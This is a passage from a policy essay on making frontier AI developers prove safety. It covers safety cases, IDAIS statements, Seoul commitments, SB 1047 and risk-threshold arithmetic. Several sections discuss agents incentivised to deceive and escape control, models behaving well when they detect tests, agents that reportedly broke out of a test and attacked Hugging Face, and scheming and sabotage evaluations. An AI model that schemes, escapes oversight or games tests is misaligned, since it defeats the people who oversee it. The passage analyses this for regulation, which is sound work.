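Independence is hard to keep when a few companies have most of the expertise. The American framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticises would have a government centre develop the missing test methods with the firms it measures. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the firms have the models. But a company that helps write the test can steer it towards what its model already does well, and such steering is harder to spot than a missing result.

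One co-author of the Bengio paper was pleased that there was "no participation from industry" in the text the Center for Human-Compatible AI had published. This was not quite true, since Pieter Abbeel had co-founded a robotics company. The comment shows that the co-authors thought a conflict of interest could damage even a recommendation.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Most software improves because people use it, complain and get a new version. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can switch it off and fix it. Requiring developers to prove safety in advance means losing some of this learning, and someone who trusts trial and error will think that loses too much.

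Trial and error works only if someone can still correct the error. Bengio and colleagues were thinking of cases where no one could. An autonomous system might copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do, and people might permanently lose control of it. A regulator that wrongly refuses a model can approve it the next year, but it may be unable to undo the approval of a system like this.

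The evidence that AI could cause such a loss is largely expert opinion and theory. In May 2023, more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to TIME, the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies would find it hard to argue that the danger is too fanciful to regulate, but the signatures do not establish how likely it is. The attack on Hugging Face lends a little support to both sides, because OpenAI's agents did serious damage that nobody had planned, but OpenAI was then able to contain them.

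Publishing a model is irreversible in a more ordinary way, because the developer cannot recall the copies, whatever it later discovers. The same is true if the model is stolen. So even someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control has reason to want more proof before a developer publishes a model than before it starts a small trial on its own servers.

### What other industries can teach

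Companies already make safety cases in aviation, medical devices and defence software, and Bengio and colleagues asked AI developers to do the same. This precedent does not prove much by itself, since American companies can sell dietary supplements and most ordinary software without approval. Aircraft are regulated more strictly because a failure can kill people who had no way of protecting themselves. Whether frontier AI should be treated like aircraft depends on whether it could do comparable harm, so the precedent supports the argument only if the premise about irreversible harm, or at least serious harm, is true.

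A more damaging difference is that the older industries know what to look for. Karnofsky (2024) notes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that risk assessment for nuclear plants concentrates on accidents that could damage the reactor core. Drug trials measure effects that researchers define beforehand. For AI, assessing even the single danger of chemical and biological weapons would require finding out which steps of making a weapon a model can help with, how much it helps different kinds of people, and whether those people could get round the safeguards or steal the model. Assessors would have to do this without the failure records that nuclear engineers rely on.

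Some safety practices in the older industries do not depend on statistics. A company can make a named person responsible for each risk, have its board question that person's decisions, and protect its auditors from pressure by colleagues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adapts principles from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries into 65 weighted criteria and uses them to assess the safety policies of 12 AI companies. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge of this. A good score would show that a company has a sensible procedure, but an aircraft maker also has to show that the aircraft itself is structurally sound.

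### A light demand that gets heavier

People who disagree about the future of AI can support the same rule if its strictness depends on how AI actually develops. Someone who expects progress to stall should expect developers to meet the burden of proof easily, because their models will stay weak and it is easy to show that a weak model is safe. The University of Oxford release describes policies built on this idea, with strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress was slow.

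This premise is in some tension with the one about testing. To show that a model is weak, a developer has to rule out dangerous capabilities, which tests supposedly cannot do reliably. The two premises are consistent only while models fail the tests by a wide margin, as a model that cannot write a working 20-line program would if tested on attacking a power grid.

For cyberattacks, the period when safety was easy to show seems to be over at the frontier. After the British tests, OpenAI could not argue that Astra was too weak to carry out an attack. It would have to argue that its filters work, that its customers cannot remove them and that nobody will steal the model, each of which is harder to show than weakness. The premise still holds for the many smaller, much less capable models. But it is no reassurance to the leading companies, which will face the heaviest demand for proof when their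 models are most valuable.

### How small the risk has to be

A simple calculation shows why a regulator might refuse a model that is very probably safe. Suppose that releasing it would bring society a benefit of $1 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, which is 10,000 times as much. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, and suppose that a catastrophe also wipes out the benefit. Refusing the model brings neither the benefit nor the loss. Releasing it is better on average only if

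(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 10,000, which gives *p* < 1/10,001

If the loss from a catastrophe would be 10,000 times the benefit, refusal is right when the probability of catastrophe is above about one in 10,000. If the loss were only ten times the benefit, the threshold would be one in 11.

Suppose that a review leaves the regulator 99% sure that the model is harmless, and that the model has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe if it is not. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 1% of 5%, or one in 2,000, which is five times too high. On these figures, the regulator should still refuse the model, although 99% certainty would satisfy most people in most disputes. The calculation therefore supports a high standard of proof as well as a burden on the developer.

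The limit depends on the assumptions. If a refusal only delays the model by one year, and the model would have been useful for twenty, society loses about a twentieth of the benefit. The limit then falls to about one in 200,000, provided that the year produces evidence good enough to settle the matter. If a rival company would probably release a similar model anyway, so that refusal only halves the probability of catastrophe, the limit rises to one in 5,001. This is one reason why a burden of proof in a single country achieves less than one shared between countries.

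The calculation also treats a loss of $10 trillion as exactly 10,000 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. Many people would reject any such ratio for a catastrophe that ends a civilisation, and would want a lower limit or none at all.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

The calculation depends on *p*, which nobody knows. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of such risks. A forecaster can estimate a risk from how often similar things have happened, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Human extinction caused by AI has no precedent, and nobody has a theory that yields its probability. Estimates of it therefore rest on personal judgement, and writing them as percentages makes them look more scientific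 than they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and that governments do not spend much on defending against an alien invasion. They also think that a state needs better grounds for limiting people's freedom than a belief that reasonable people can reject.

The paper is right about numerical risk estimates. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 and another at one in a million, the regulator in the example can reach either decision by choosing which expert to rely on. Whether a company met a numerical threshold for extinction risk would depend mostly on which forecasters it picked.

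If nobody can estimate a model's risk, it does not follow that the model should be released, because nobody can show that the risk is small either. The regulator still has to allow the release or refuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the government because it restricts freedom, while Bengio and colleagues put it on the developer because the developer creates the risk. That disagreement is political and moral, and a better forecast would not resolve it. The comparison with aliens is also weak, because companies are spending billions of dollars on building AI, and none are building aliens.

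A regulator can avoid some of the difficulty by asking for claims that people can check. An experiment can test whether a stranger can make the model produce working attack software, but not whether the model will end civilisation. A set of such narrow claims cannot establish a probability of extinction, but it gives the two sides something better to argue about than their intuitions.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses a wider group of researchers who want governments to hold off on far-reaching rules until there is compelling evidence. Some of them propose research milestones, such as a classification of the ways AI could do harm. They also support registration, testing and incident reports, but give regulators no particular role in these. But much of the evidence belongs to companies that gain from the delay. A legal duty to produce it should appeal to these researchers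 too, since it wouldn't commit anyone to a decision.

### Lost benefits and protected companies

Suppose a new model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, but its developer needs six months to satisfy a regulator. About 5,000 people would die because of the delay. Nobody would know who they were, but the victims of a wrongly approved model would be widely known, so an official who wants to keep their job will tend to reject too many models. Critics of drug regulation have made this complaint for decades.

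Russell expected companies to object that "regulation stifles innovation" and called this "ridiculous" in the University of Oxford release, which does not answer the objection. Frank Hutter, a co-author from the University of Freiburg, gave a better reply in the same release, arguing that the right regulation would give companies a financial reason to shift spending from making the most capable systems more powerful to making them safer. He also wanted research on less capable open-source systems to remain easy. If a company can sell a model only after showing that it is safe, methods for showing safety become worth paying for. According to the release, only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, so there was plenty of room for more safety research.

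Hutter's reply does not help the 5,000 patients. A regulator could help some of them by letting hospitals use the model under supervision while the review continues, because limits that are acceptable for 50 hospitals need not be acceptable for the whole world. The regulator should also count the dangers that a model might reduce. If a model had a one in 5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one in 6,000 chance of causing an equally bad one, refusing it would make the world slightly less safe. A developer who claims this should have to show it, but under a rule that covers only the risks of release, the regulator would ignore the claim even if it were true.

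A burden of proof may also protect the leading companies. Bengio answers that only the largest models would need a licence, but this leaves out the cost of the proof. If a convincing safety case costs $20 million, it adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 20% to that of a $100 million one. The leaders can also draw on years of records from earlier models, which newcomers lack. The rule would also reach smaller firms over time, because it depends on what a model can do, and developers keep finding cheaper ways to match last year's best models.

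Governments could reduce this advantage by publishing the test methods and the successful arguments, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The second company to make a given argument would then spend much less than the first. Some advantage would remain, and people who consider the danger serious will think this drawback acceptable.

### Starting before the science is ready

Karnofsky has a different complaint. Some people want to delay AI development until risk management is good enough to provide high assurance, and others want to delay regulation until then. He thinks neither group will get what it wants soon, and that the wait could last decades, because reliable answers about a danger may be impossible to find until systems that clearly pose it exist.

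He proposes that companies manage risk the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He regards the first if-then commitments as early versions. Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory", and OpenAI marked its own as a "Beta". He thinks critics who complained that such documents lacked rigour were comparing them with rigorous commitments that nobody could yet write. He would rather they asked how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists the open questions and resolves them.

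Governments cannot revise their rules so easily, because every change to a law means another political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggests laws that make companies publish their risk practices and submit to outside audits, but leave the details to them. He also suggests expert institutes with limited powers, and laws that guide courts when people sue over harm. These measures require developers to produce evidence, but a company could comply with all of them and still release a model that nobody had shown to be safe.

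Karnofsky discloses at the end of the article that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument does not depend on his motives, but it favours the approach these companies had already chosen.

Karnofsky is persuasive about starting early, because a regulator that refused to read any safety case until the science had matured would not learn how to read one. His approach is riskier as a complete plan, because revising a policy after a failure helps only if the failure was survivable. Frequent revision is also, by itself, weak evidence of progress. Karnofsky mentions that Anthropic made many changes to its policy to gain flexibility, which a company can use to protect people better or to release its next model sooner.

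Karnofsky's proposal and a burden of proof can work together if the developer proves its case in stages. It might first show that a small version of a model is safe to train, then use what it learned to argue for a larger one, and test the larger one with a few users before a wide release. Early cases would be rough, so the regulator would demand wide safety margins. This would give Karnofsky his early start without letting a company take the largest step on the weakest evidence. Staging would not help with a danger that appears only in the full-size model.

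### Agents that no test can clear

Three of the *Science* paper's co-authors, Bengio, Russell and Hadfield, had gone further six weeks earlier in a short article in the same journal on AI systems that cannot be safely tested. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024) discusses long-term planning agents, which choose actions by estimating how well each will serve a goal over a long period. Some of these agents learn by reinforcement, meaning that they receive a numerical reward and learn to get more of it.

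An agent that runs a warehouse might receive a point for every parcel it sends out. The staff can change its goal or switch it off, and either would lower its score. If the agent plans only an hour ahead, it has little reason to prevent this, but a capable enough agent that plans ten years ahead would collect more points if it first made sure that nobody could interfere. This incentive arises even when the goal is harmless. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has a reason to deceive people and to escape their control if it gets the chance.

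Testing such an agent poses a dilemma. In a sealed simulation, a capable agent may realise that it has no real opportunity to escape, so it behaves well and waits. If the testers give it a real opportunity, they will learn whether it tries to escape, but perhaps too late to stop it. *Position*, a 2025 paper on regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take, likewise warns that testing for existential risks in real environments is dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test, though METR did not think they were trying to gain lasting control.

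Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers "should not be permitted to build" sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments tightly control the resources needed to build them. Their argument is based on ideal planners. Real AI systems learn inconsistent habits from their training, and one that usually plans well may not pursue any goal as reliably as the argument assumes. Critics can fairly ask for an example, but if Cohen and colleagues are right, the most dangerous agents would take care not to provide one.

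If no adequate test exists, a developer that relies on tests can never meet its burden of proof, so the rule in the *Science* paper and the ban in the earlier article both lead to refusal. Under the burden of proof, however, a developer could later get permission by presenting another kind of evidence, such as a mathematical guarantee or a reliable way to read an agent's goals from its internal workings, while a ban would require a change in the law first. The advantage of a ban is that a regulator never has to resist a long, expensive and mistaken safety case from a company that badly wants approval.

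A ban must also define which models it covers. Developers train many current language models first to predict text and then, by reinforcement learning, to complete longer and longer tasks. It is unclear when such a model becomes a long-term planning agent, or a sufficiently capable one. Every developer would have an incentive to place its own model just outside the definition. If the evidence on whether a model met the definition was inconclusive, a regulator would again have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

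## Safety cases and the standard of proof in the Venice statement

### Less proof for weaker models

When the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met again, in Venice in early September 2024, the scientists proposed that the proof required for a model depend on its capability, a question the Beijing signatories had not addressed. They proposed early-warning thresholds, which IDAIS defines as levels of capability "indicating that a model may cross or come close to crossing a red line". A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above it should submit a high-confidence safety case.

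The signatories thought tests were too coarse to guarantee that an advanced model was safe. But their plan also relies on tests to decide whether a model crosses the threshold. If the testers miss a capability, or the model hides it, the developer stays under the lighter rules. A regulator could partly fix this by reading the word "may" literally and demanding a safety case whenever the test results are inconclusive, as they were in the biologists' report on the invented model.

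The threshold also has to be low enough to leave time for a safety case to be written and reviewed. Suppose this takes six months and some dangerous ability doubles every four months. The ability will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time, so the threshold can be no higher than about 35% of the red-line level. A threshold at half the red-line level would give only four months' warning. If a single training run takes a model from below the threshold to beyond the red line, there is no warning.

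The signatories wanted each country to have an authority that could detect dangers such as models improving themselves, and act on them. "Who are you going to call?" Gillian Hadfield, one of the signatories, asked of that scenario in a New York Times article reprinted as Portside's *Sunday Science*.

At their London meeting in April 2026, the scientists went back to recommending tests. Their statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), does not mention safety cases. It recommends that governments and developers agree on levels of cyberattack capability that trigger tests before deployment and a delayed release, "codified through a legal compact". A legally binding delay is a firmer consequence than anything in the Venice text. But the London signatories did not specify what a developer would have to show to end the delay, so either side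 could bear the burden of proof once it began.

### What developers must do and what states could require

The Venice signatories put some of their demands much more strongly than others.

| Demand | Strength |
|---|---|
| Developers show national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines | "must" |
| Developers submit a safety case for models above the threshold | "should" |
| States order regular capability tests, and independent audits before deployment | "should mandate" |
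| Independent experts approve the safety case before further training or deployment | "could require" |

The optional step, requiring experts to approve the safety case, matters most for the burden of proof because a developer with an unconvincing case would have to stop. Without that step, the developer still "must demonstrate" safety to an authority, but the signatories did not say what the authority should do if it remains unconvinced. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, says that authorities should require developers to "present" their safety cases before deployment, which a developer could do even with a bad one.

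The statement also leaves unclear when the duty begins. In their English summary, the signatories ask for a safety case before deployment. In the body, companies must satisfy the authorities about systems they "develop or deploy", and the experts' approval could come before further training. The official Chinese summary requires a highly credible argument for safety once a model's capabilities exceed the threshold, but omits "prior to deploying". Under that wording, OpenAI would have had to present a safety case for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though it was still testing them. In 2026, OpenAI itself proposed safety cases for training.

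The auditors would have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. For the most advanced systems, the safety case should also discuss the developer's organisation, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. This evidence is useful because a test result depends partly on the people who produced it. For example, if the head of testing loses a bonus whenever a launch is late, a reviewer should want to know who decided that three weeks of testing were enough. The signatories also suggested that AI engineers have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do.

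Developers would have to keep proving that their models were safe after release. The signatories wanted automated checks on model behavior, a central database of incidents, and reports on where critical systems rely on AI. They worried especially about models interacting with each other and with users in ways that nobody can predict from tests of a single model.

Countries would aim to recognise each other's safety cases. Developers would then not have to prove the same thing separately in each country, but they could also take a weak case to the most lenient regulator and use that approval everywhere else. To address this risk, the signatories proposed research on ways for states to verify each other's claims, including claims that the protections described in a safety case are in place.

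### Two versions of the standard

Two versions of the Venice text describe a good safety case differently. The English original in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) calls for "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. The version in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the magazine Noema, has developers show that the design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner".

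The official wording is the one that mentions the scientific community. Tsinghua AIR took its text from the organisers' account and printed it beside the official Chinese translation, which sets the same standard. The Noema text is undated but looks like an earlier draft. In it, the signatories want research funds to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development, a fraction that recalls the Beijing statement. The official text says only "a significant fraction". The scientists probably replaced the number with this vaguer phrase before publication, though this is a guess from comparing the texts.

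Both versions set a standard of high confidence. The Noema wording is clearer about its object, a low probability of harm, without defining how low. The official wording replaces this with "safe", which contains no risk threshold, and adds a judge. A regulator would need to combine parts of both, with a limit on the risk and a judge of whether the developer has met it.

The official text also drops the word "transparent". A company could claim that its analysis would convince scientists, but keep it secret to protect its business or to avoid helping attackers. That claim means little unless some scientists can read the analysis.

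The signatories say that convincing the scientific community is common practice in other safety-critical fields. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes a different practice, in which a developer typically prepares the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator receives it. The reviewers may be scientists, but the process does not require a whole discipline to agree.

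### Can a divided field be the judge?

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Yann LeCun has dismissed the fear that AI might wipe out humanity, so he might accept a safety case with little evidence. Other researchers would reject any safety case for a very capable system. The signatories wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control such systems. If most of the field shares that view, no safety case for such a system could meet the Venice standard yet.

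For less extreme systems, much depends on how the scientists vote. Suppose 30% of researchers would reject every safety case for a frontier model, 20% would accept every one, and the other half can tell a sound case from an unsound one. Then 70% of researchers would accept a sound case and 20% would accept an unsound one. A regulator picks nine researchers at random.

- If all nine must agree, a sound case passes with probability 0.7^9, or about 4%.
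- If five are enough, a sound case passes about 90% of the time and an unsound one about 2% of the time.

A divided field can therefore serve as a judge by majority vote if enough of its members judge well, which is doubtful. Researchers learn from the same papers and may all overlook the same flaw, but the calculation treats their votes as independent. The regulator might also not pick the nine people at random, and could get almost any verdict by choosing the right ones.

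Asking the panel narrower questions would help. Researchers who disagree about whether AI threatens civilisation may still agree that a test used too few attempts, or that its results do not support the developer's conclusion. The regulator can then decide how much risk to accept, which is not a scientific question.

### How a safety case fits together

A safety case starts with a top-level claim about a particular release. The developer divides it into subclaims, supports each with evidence, and states its assumptions. A good case also specifies what observation would disprove each subclaim.

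Suppose a developer wants to offer a coding model to 1,000 vetted companies for six months. The model runs on the developer's servers, behind filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. The top claim in the safety case is that this release will not enable anyone who could not otherwise shut down a hospital's network to do so.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
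|---|---|---|---|
| The model is incapable of giving that much help | It failed all 200 attempts on simulated hospital networks, some with expert help | Real networks are no easier to attack | One success, in a test or in use |
| The filters stop anyone who tries to use it for an attack | Hired testers failed to get past them in 1,000 hours | Attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers | A trick that reliably gets past the filters |
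| Nobody can steal the model and run it without the filters | An outside security team failed to steal it in a month | No employee helps the thief | An unexplained transfer of files as large as the model |

The top claim holds if the model is incapable, even if the filters fail. It also holds if the model is capable, provided that the filters work and nobody steals it. Suppose the developer puts the chance of being wrong at 10% for the model's incapability, 10% for the filters and 5% for theft. The filters and the security together fail with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 14.5%. If the errors are independent, the chance that the top claim is false is

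0.1 × 0.145 ≈ 1.5%

But perhaps the same firm tested both the model and the filters. If there is a 5% chance that its staff missed a technique that would defeat both subclaims, the top claim has at least a 5% chance of being false, more than three times the developer's figure. A reviewer can find this weakness because the developer has set out how the subclaims depend on each other. It would be much harder to spot in separate test reports.

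The safety case covers only the conditions it describes, so it would no longer apply if the developer sold the model to the public, trained it further, or connected it to a tool that the testers had never tried. The Venice signatories wanted software to check that the assumptions of a model's safety case still hold while the model is running, and to shut it down safely if somebody uses it outside those limits. Such software can easily detect when the number of customers passes a limit of 1,000, but it cannot detect that an attacker is more patient than the testers were.

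### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases*, published by Clymer and colleagues in March 2024, had sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one even if the system tried to cause it, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The developer can also defer to a trusted AI adviser that has judged the system safe.

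They expected developers to rely on inability at first and to need the other arguments as models improved. In the example, the failed attacks support an argument from inability, and the filters and guarded servers are controls. An argument from trustworthiness needs evidence about what a model will try to do, and that evidence has to account for the possibility that the model is pretending. Deferring to an AI adviser still requires somebody to show first that the adviser is trustworthy.

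Buhl and colleagues were more concerned with how companies would use safety cases in practice. They saw safety cases as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's. Such a policy covers a whole company, while a safety case covers one system, so a company could use the case to explain how it had followed its policy, including the parts that require judgement. For example, if the policy requires testers to try hard to bring out a capability, the company has to explain in the safety case how hard they tried and why that was enough. A company could start doing this internally, before any law required it.

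### Guarantees and proofs

The Beijing signatories had mentioned quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to show that a system would not cross a red line. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the strongest case for proofs in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Under their proposal, a person would specify a property that a program must have. A powerful AI system would then search for a program and a proof that the program has the property, and a small, simple checker would verify every step of the proof. Checking a proof doesn't take great ingenuity, even when finding it does, so nobody would have to trust the AI system that found it.

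*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, sets out a more general plan. The plan has three parts: a model of the world that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI's actions have only acceptable effects. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty.

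For an insulin pump, the unacceptable effect might be a dose above a set limit in any hour. Engineers can describe the pump's software and motor precisely enough to prove that this cannot happen unless a part breaks. To prove that a chatbot will never help anyone make a biological weapon, they would have to define "help" and describe chemistry, disease and what people do with advice just as precisely. Even a mathematically valid proof does not guarantee safety if it is based on a wrong description of the world.

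Researchers have proved properties of smaller systems. In 2009 an Australian team announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, for avoiding collisions between aircraft. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved how accurately some very small networks, built like language models, picked the largest number from a short list. Frontier models have many billions of adjustable numbers, and their tasks are far harder to define.

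AI systems have also become much better at finding proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check. This progress helps with the search for proofs, which Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines to do. It helps less with describing the world and deciding what counts as harm, which are harder parts of their plan when the system is a chatbot.

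For now, proofs are most useful for the ordinary software around a model. In the hospital example, a developer might prove that the program that controls access to the model's files never releases them without two authorised signatures. That would support the subclaim about theft, but it would not rule out theft by two dishonest employees, and it would not show what the model can do.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

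On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, but it missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe, which probably destroyed the aircraft.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. QinetiQ, an outside company, was supposed to provide independent advice, but Haddon-Cave found that it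 had failed to do so properly. Hiring an independent reviewer therefore does not guarantee that anyone will read the case critically.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized safety cases in general in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted them to look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases worked better than other kinds of regulation.

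Putting the burden of proof on developers creates a serious problem, because it gives them a reason to argue one side. In court, the other party attacks the claimant's evidence, but a developer that submits a safety case has no opponent unless the regulator provides one. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside each safety case, so that someone has the job of arguing that the system is dangerous. The regulator could pay the team making the risk case more for finding a fatal flaw than for finding nothing. The team would also need the same access to the model as the developer's own testers, or it would lose arguments because it knew less.

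Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He thought a careful one would have revealed the fire hazard and saved the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them short enough to read and use. Britain had made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, because the official inquiry concluded that operators needed to examine their own hazards systematically.

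It will be hard to keep AI safety cases as short as he prefers. A developer may have to cover several dangers, each with its own tests and assumptions, and update the whole case when the model changes. But a reviewer given two weeks to read 400 pages will mostly check whether the expected headings are there. A one-page summary of the subclaims, with the observation that would refute each, would at least show the reviewer where to start.

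### The first cases for real models

In 2025, developers and researchers began to publish safety arguments detailed enough for others to criticise. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (2025), by Clymer and others, describes an imaginary company. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's protections, and a statistical model then estimates how many attackers would give up and how much risk would remain. The Venice signatories wanted this kind of quantitative analysis. But the result also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which the developer has to estimate from expert opinion.

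In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested frontier models to support an argument that a model is unable to scheme, or secretly pursue its own goals against its developer's wishes. They examined whether models could get around oversight and how much they understood about their own situation, and found no worrying level of either ability. Because the argument depends on inability, it stops applying when the models improve. It also assumes that the models did not fail on purpose.

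Anthropic came closer to a complete case in October 2025, with a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work of its users or of Anthropic itself. The report concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe in this way was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic had an internal team and METR review the argument. Both accepted the conclusion but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence, and suggested improvements for later reports.

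Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but thought some claims needed more analysis. It was concerned that the model might have recognised Anthropic's behavioural tests as tests, and that the tests might have missed milder misconduct.

METR's reviews are much more useful than a company's assurance, because METR could disagree in public. But they fall short of the Venice proposals. Two reviewers can agree that a risk is "very low" and have quite different levels in mind, because the phrase does not specify a number. Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer and did not need METR's approval. The pilot report also appeared five months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, too late for an unfavourable review to prevent the release.

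## How far governments and developers took up the demand

Most of the measures that governments and companies adopted from late 2023 on require a developer to report what it has found or to follow its own policy. A company can do both and still release a model that nobody has shown to be safe. One of the two main exceptions was the first draft of a Californian bill, which would have required developers to rule out certain dangers. Legislators later weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The other exception was that Anthropic and OpenAI began to treat some models as dangerous because they could not show that the models were safe.

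### Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 November 2023, the day after the Ditchley statement came out, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023). They affirmed that companies developing unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", through testing and other measures. This responsibility does not by itself require companies to prove beforehand that their systems are safe.

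The UK government, which chaired the summit, reported in a separate statement that participants had agreed that the risks of new models needed rigorous assessment before and after deployment. They also called safety a "shared responsibility", which leaves it unclear who bears the burden of proof when the assessment is inconclusive.

Sixteen companies made more definite promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and would check how close its models came to them. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue developing or deploying it only if it judged that its precautions brought the remaining risk back below the threshold. "In the extreme",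 each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Under this promise, a company that cannot tell whether its precautions are good enough would have to wait. The promise therefore contains a burden of persuasion, but only after the model has reached a threshold. If a report were inconclusive, like the biologists' report on the invented model, a company could decide that the model had not reached its threshold and carry on.

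The companies also kept most of the decisions for themselves. They chose the thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and they judged whether a model had crossed them. They set no standard of proof. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, which would have taken the choice of thresholds away from the companies. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without shared thresholds.

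Every company had to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies. All three included conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's precautions were insufficient. The three developers also intended to explore oversight by outsiders or boards.

The Seoul text cites none of the scientists' calls, and it appeared only a day after the *Science* paper. But Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement in March, joined the commitments, so Concordia AI's complaint that the company had promised nothing concrete no longer held. ByteDance, whose head of research had also signed the statement, was not among the original sixteen companies.

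### A duty to rule danger out

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

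Under the bill, a model had a hazardous capability if it could enable harms such as a weapon that caused mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later changes, such as further training or a connection to new tools.

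This is a full burden of proof, and the biologists' report could not have met it, because it left open what a modified model could do. Excluding a capability before training is even harder, because there is no model to test. The bill therefore offered an easier option, letting a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than one already known to lack hazardous capabilities. That would have helped companies that were catching up, but not the company with the most capable model.

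A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but it had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety protocol with tests that outsiders could repeat. After training, it had to test the model and try again to make the determination. If it failed again, it could still release the model with safeguards. The bill prohibited training or release only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

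The developer made the determination itself and sent a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Perjury requires a knowing lie, so an executive who was honestly wrong would not have committed it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, a developer that made a good-faith error would also count as complying if it reported the error promptly and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The office could review certificates and advise the state's attorney general, but developers did not need its approval.

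### From exclusion to reasonable care

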